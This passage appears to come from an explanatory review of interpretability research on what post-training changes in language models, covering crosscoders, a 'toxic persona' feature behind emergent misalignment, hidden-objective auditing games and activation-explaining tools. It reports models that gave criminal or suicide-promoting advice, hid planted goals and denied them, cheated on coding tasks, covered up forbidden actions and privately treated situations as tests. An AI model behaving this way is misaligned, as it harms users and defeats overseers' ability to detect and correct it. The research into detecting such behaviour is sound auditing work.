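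Other kinds of training can hide an ability in a similar way. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested "unlearning" methods, which are meant to make a model forget hazardous knowledge. Most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it.

Training can also use the same neurons for different goals. *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that the neurons most important for safety overlap heavily with those most important for helpfulness, while those for reasoning are separate. When the researchers activated the shared neurons in the pattern that helpfulness training produces, the model became less safe, and when they used the pattern from safety training, it became less helpful. This may partly explain why Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data conflicted in 2022.

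### What is new in a chat model

An SAE trained on one model may miss features that only the other has. In 2024, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the crosscoder, which learns a single dictionary for two models. Both models read the same text. Each feature has one strength, f, shared by the two models, but a separate direction for each:

base activity ≈ Σ f_j × base direction_j

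chat activity ≈ Σ f_j × chat direction_j

If a feature is useless for rebuilding the base model's activity, its base direction should shrink to a length of zero. With b for the length of the base direction and c for the length of the chat direction, the usual score is

½ × (1 + (c − b) / max(b, c))

A score of 0.5 means the feature is equally prominent in both models, and a score of 1 means it appears only in the chat model.

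Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, found that the original crosscoder made many old features look new. To keep the number of active features small, its training adds a cost for the length of every direction. A simplified version shows the problem. Suppose a feature's true contribution to a model is a, and the crosscoder chooses b to minimise

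(a − b)² + λb

where λ is the cost of length. The best b is a − λ/2, or zero if a is smaller than λ/2. With λ = 1, a contribution of 3 in the chat model shrinks to 2.5, while a contribution of 0.4 in the base model disappears. The feature then counts as exclusive to the chat model, although the base model has it too.

The original method classified 3,176 features of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, as exclusive to the chat version. A check showed that most of them also helped explain the base model's activity. Minder and colleagues therefore trained a crosscoder that limits the number of active features directly instead of penalizing length. Most of the features it classified as exclusive to the chat version passed the same check.

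Many of these features are easy to interpret. One activates when a user says something false. Another activates on personal questions, with a strength of 57 for "When were you scared?" and 16 for "When are people scared?" Several relate to refusals and respond to different triggers. One activates when a user insults a nationality but doesn't respond at all to a question about bombs.

To measure how much the features matter, the researchers took the base model's activity, added features in the form they take in the chat model, and ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers. They then compared the predictions with the chat model's usual ones. The two models differ most at the beginning of a reply, where the full dictionary closed 78% of the gap over the first few tokens. Of the 3,176 highest-scoring features, the higher-scoring half closed 50% of the gap and the lower-scoring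 half closed 6%.

About 40% of the chat features activate mainly on the markers that separate the user's messages from the assistant's. Replacing the base model's activity at only those markers with the chat model's worked about as well as adding the top half of the features. Much of what makes Gemma a chat model seems to depend on the conversation format. This would fit Anthropic's experience that harmlessness training in ordinary chats did not fully carry over to stories about AI agents, although the crosscoder study didn't test such stories.

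The dictionary is less complete than these figures suggest. Over full replies it closed 59% of the gap, and the activity it failed to rebuild contained at least as much information about the chat model's behaviour as the activity it rebuilt. The comparison also covers all of Gemma's post-training, so it can't separate the effects of RLHF from those of SFT. It also can't distinguish concepts that post-training created from old ones that now activate in new places.

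### The villain in GPT-4o

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) used a sparse autoencoder to study why GPT-4o became hostile after fine-tuning on insecure code. They got the same effect with incorrect advice in eight areas, including health, law and car maintenance, using 6,000 examples in each. After training on bad advice about cars, the model suggested robbing a bank when asked for ways to make money quickly.

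The researchers' sparse autoencoder had 2.1 million features. They ran 44 test prompts through GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning, and kept the 1,000 most promising of the features that had become stronger. They then steered the model with each one and identified the ten with the largest effect on misalignment.

The most powerful of the ten features was one they named "toxic persona". In ordinary text, it activates most strongly on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o made the model misaligned, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed their bad behaviour. Several of the other features related to sarcasm, such as satirical bad advice.

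Wang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o learned many characters in pretraining, including some bad ones. Fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens a character who gives such advice, because that character makes the training answers more probable, and it strengthens the character's other habits too. This could happen quickly. Suppose a model starts with odds of 1 to 10,000 that the assistant is a villain, and each piece of bad advice is ten times as probable from a villain as from an ordinary assistant. After four examples the odds are even, and after five they are 10 to 1 in favor of a villain.

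Real networks learn much more slowly, and they don't seem to settle on a single character. Suppose one answer in twenty is bad, and a villain is half as likely as a benign character to give a good answer. Twenty examples would then multiply the villain's odds by about 0.00002, practically ruling it out. Yet the toxic persona feature became substantially stronger when only 5% of the training data was bad.

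At that point, the researchers' tests still detected no misalignment, so the feature gave an earlier warning than the model's answers did. Misaligned answers appeared only when the share of bad data was higher, around 25% for health advice and 75% for code.

Most of these experiments used SFT, but the researchers also trained o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, by reinforcement learning, using a language model to reward inaccurate answers. Neither method used human comparisons. o3-mini also became misaligned, and its written reasoning sometimes referred to a "bad boy persona". Because a reward is one number per answer and contains far less information than a written example, Wang and colleagues infer that broad misalignment is easy to reach from the model's starting point.

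OpenAI also found misalignment incidentally in a model whose training was closer to RLHF. It had trained this "helpful-only" GPT-4o, which it keeps for internal tests, against a reward model to answer every query. Before the model was trained on any bad advice, 7% of its answers on the test were misaligned. Some recommended suicide to vulnerable users, a behavior OpenAI had not known about. The researchers think the misalignment probably spread from the helpful-only training.

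The toxic persona feature may come from stories in the training data. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models. Strengthening one of them could make an aligned model misbehave up to 62% of the time. They searched a million web documents for text that matched these features, and the results were full of villains, domination and harmful agency, as one would expect if models learn such characters from stories. Retraining a model without these documents would be a stronger test.

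### The assistant as a character

If a model has learned many characters, the helpful assistant may be one of them. *The Assistant Axis* (2026), a study from the MATS and Anthropic Fellows research programmes, links this default character to a single direction in a model's activity. The direction also seems to reflect the kinds of human character that the assistant draws on.

Users can move a model away from the assistant end of this direction with deliberate prompts, and it can also drift during certain natural conversations. Such drift could plausibly explain how a chatbot can begin politely and later behave strangely. It might be why Bing's Sydney turned hostile mostly in long conversations, but nobody has published measurements of Sydney's internal activity.

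The direction describes a model's state during a conversation. It can help explain a strange reply, but it doesn't show whether pretraining, SFT or RLHF made the assistant's character fragile.

Anthropic's *persona selection model* turns the idea into a general theory of AI assistants. Anthropic trains Claude to be warm and to have good character, but it argues that human-like behaviour is the default even without this training. The company writes that it wouldn't know how to train an assistant that wasn't human-like.

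### A hidden objective

Developers also want to know whether training has given a model a goal that its answers don't reveal. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic set up a game to test whether auditors could discover such a goal. They gave a language model false beliefs about reward models and trained it to act on those beliefs, so that its hidden objective was to please reward models. The false beliefs included that reward models give recipes a higher score if they include chocolate, even when it is inappropriate, and that they penalise a certain programming construct in Kotlin.

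Teams of auditors who did not know about the objective then investigated the model. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) recounts that teams identified the objective using several techniques, including inspecting the model's active SAE features.

*Diff Mining* (2026) found traces of the same objective without SAEs. The method compares the scores a model gives to possible next tokens before and after fine-tuning, and lists the tokens that stand out. For the audited model, the list included "chocolate" and "Kotlin". With Spanish or multilingual text, it also included colour words, which matched a bias that Marks and colleagues had held back for testing: that reward models prefer Spanish replies containing a colour word.

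A list like this might have flagged "goblin" in GPT-5.1 before anyone noticed it. But the choice of text matters, because the colour words appeared only when the researchers used Spanish or multilingual text.

Prompting a model can be a better way to find a hidden behaviour than inspecting its internals. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviours, such as flattery or secret political loyalties, in 56 models and trained the models not to admit to them. An AI agent then investigated each model with different sets of tools. The most effective tools used other language models to write varied prompts for the model being investigated.

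Models were also easier to audit when the researchers had planted the behaviour by training them on documents that described it rather than on demonstrations of it.

Szablewski and colleagues examined this dependence in more detail. They trained small open models to have three harmless habits: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and mentions of submarines in conversations about the military. They used seven training methods for each habit, adjusted so that, with a few exceptions, the models showed it about equally often. Four methods for reading a model's internals still gave very different results depending on the training method. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) revealed so little that the researchers left them out of the main results.

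One training method was more realistic than the usual extra round of SFT. The researchers repeated the original DPO stage of OLMo 2, an open model, with the habit included in some of the preference data. This often made the habit harder to find, and it was generally much harder still to find in a student model that had learned it by imitating another model's replies.

These results suggest that the usual audits are easier than real ones. A habit like ChatGPT's goblins develops during ordinary training alongside thousands of other changes, and can then pass to a new model through reused text. Training a student model on the outputs of specialist models, now a common last step, may hide habits similarly, although the student usually learns from token probabilities instead of finished replies. The experiment's models were also tiny by current standards, with about a billion parameters.

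### Old characters or new goals

This evidence may mean that post-training mostly selects among characters and abilities that a model acquired in pretraining. Lee and colleagues found the toxic neurons intact after DPO, and OpenAI and Vetter could switch misalignment on and off in their experiments using features that resemble characters from stories. Shone and Dunlap compared individual neurons before and after fine-tuning and also concluded that fine-tuning reuses functions the neurons had acquired in pretraining.

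But the methods of these studies partly favour that conclusion. Wang and colleagues trained their SAE on text from GPT-4o's pretraining data because they expected the important features to form during pretraining. Such an SAE is good at finding those features but could easily miss one that formed later. A crosscoder can find features that are prominent only in the chat model, but it can't show whether they are new.

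Most of the experiments also used little training. Wang and colleagues note that their fine-tuning was brief and that realistic post-training may be longer and broader. A few thousand examples may only bring out a character the model already has, while months of reinforcement learning could produce something that was never in the pretraining data.

The hidden-objective experiment is the best evidence here for the other reading, that training can also create new goals. Few people have probably written about someone who adds chocolate to recipes to please a reward model, and the model's response to the Spanish text suggests that it had learned something more general than a list of tricks. But the researchers planted this goal deliberately, so the experiment shows that training can produce such an objective, not that ordinary RLHF does. The new goal may also be based on a familiar kind of character,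 since stories contain many flatterers.

The two readings imply different side effects. If training selects characters, its side effects should be traits that go together in human writing, as when training on bad car advice brings out a criminal character. The goblins fit this fairly well, because people who write as playful nerds tend to like fantasy creatures. The explanation is less convincing for pigeons, and nobody has published a search of GPT-5's features to test it.

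Jack Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", because efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is harder to reconcile with the idea that training selects a whole character, since a better character should show in every context. Perhaps training on bad advice has such wide effects because it replaces the usual assistant character, while more examples of good behaviour add little to a character the model already plays.

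Some alignment training carries over to new situations, as Anthropic found when it taught Claude the reasons for good behaviour instead of only showing it examples. Many kinds of character could do the same good deed, but fewer would do it for the same reasons. If training selects among characters the model can already portray, this would explain why teaching the reasons worked better. The result would also make sense if the reasons had taught the model a new goal.

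For now, selection seems the better explanation of what short fine-tuning does, but it is unclear whether it also describes long reinforcement learning. None of these studies isolates the effect of RLHF with human comparisons. Lee and colleagues isolated DPO, Wang and colleagues examined SFT and reinforcement learning with an automatic grader, and Minder and colleagues compared models before and after all of post-training.

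### Explaining a reply, forecasting a habit

Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus on the long-term goal of fully understanding neural networks. Lindsey writes that over the past year it has shifted towards work that could help with safety immediately or within about 18 months, partly because models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning, which leaves less for people to read. The team has also helped investigate incidents in which Claude attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. Such investigations often depend on what the model was "thinking" at the time.

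One of the team's newer tools translates a model's internal activity into ordinary language. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a language model together. The first turns a list of the model's internal activity into a written description, and the second tries to rebuild the list from the description alone. Reinforcement learning rewards the pair when the rebuilt list is close to the original.

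Anthropic used the tool to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. The tool helped diagnose several kinds of worrying behaviour, and its descriptions indicated that Claude sometimes took a situation to be a test without saying so in its reply. On a benchmark with a deliberately misaligned model, AI agents with the tool did better than those without it, and could succeed even without seeing the model's training data.

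The reward depends only on how well the second copy rebuilds the activity. Training therefore does not require a description to be true, and each description needs to be checked against other evidence. The researchers found that the descriptions became more informative during training, and they confirmed the findings about Claude with other methods.

Some internal signals can predict a model's behaviour shortly before it occurs. *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models* describes a detector that uses the activity of safety neurons to predict whether a reply will be harmful before the model writes it. The toxic persona feature gives somewhat earlier warning, because it can rise before a model's answers show any misalignment. It was also stronger in a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. That model scored 0% on the main misalignment test but became more deceptive in other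 tests.

Both signals rely on researchers knowing what to look for. Wang and colleagues found the toxic persona feature with prompts that were already known to provoke misaligned answers. When they ranked features using only the fine-tuning data, the toxic persona and three sarcasm features were still among the 100 that had increased most. Someone who had never heard of emergent misalignment would have had to examine all 100 and guess which ones would cause problems. The ranking also requires a model that has already been fine-tuned, so it could help a company decide whether to release a model, but not whether to fine-tune it.
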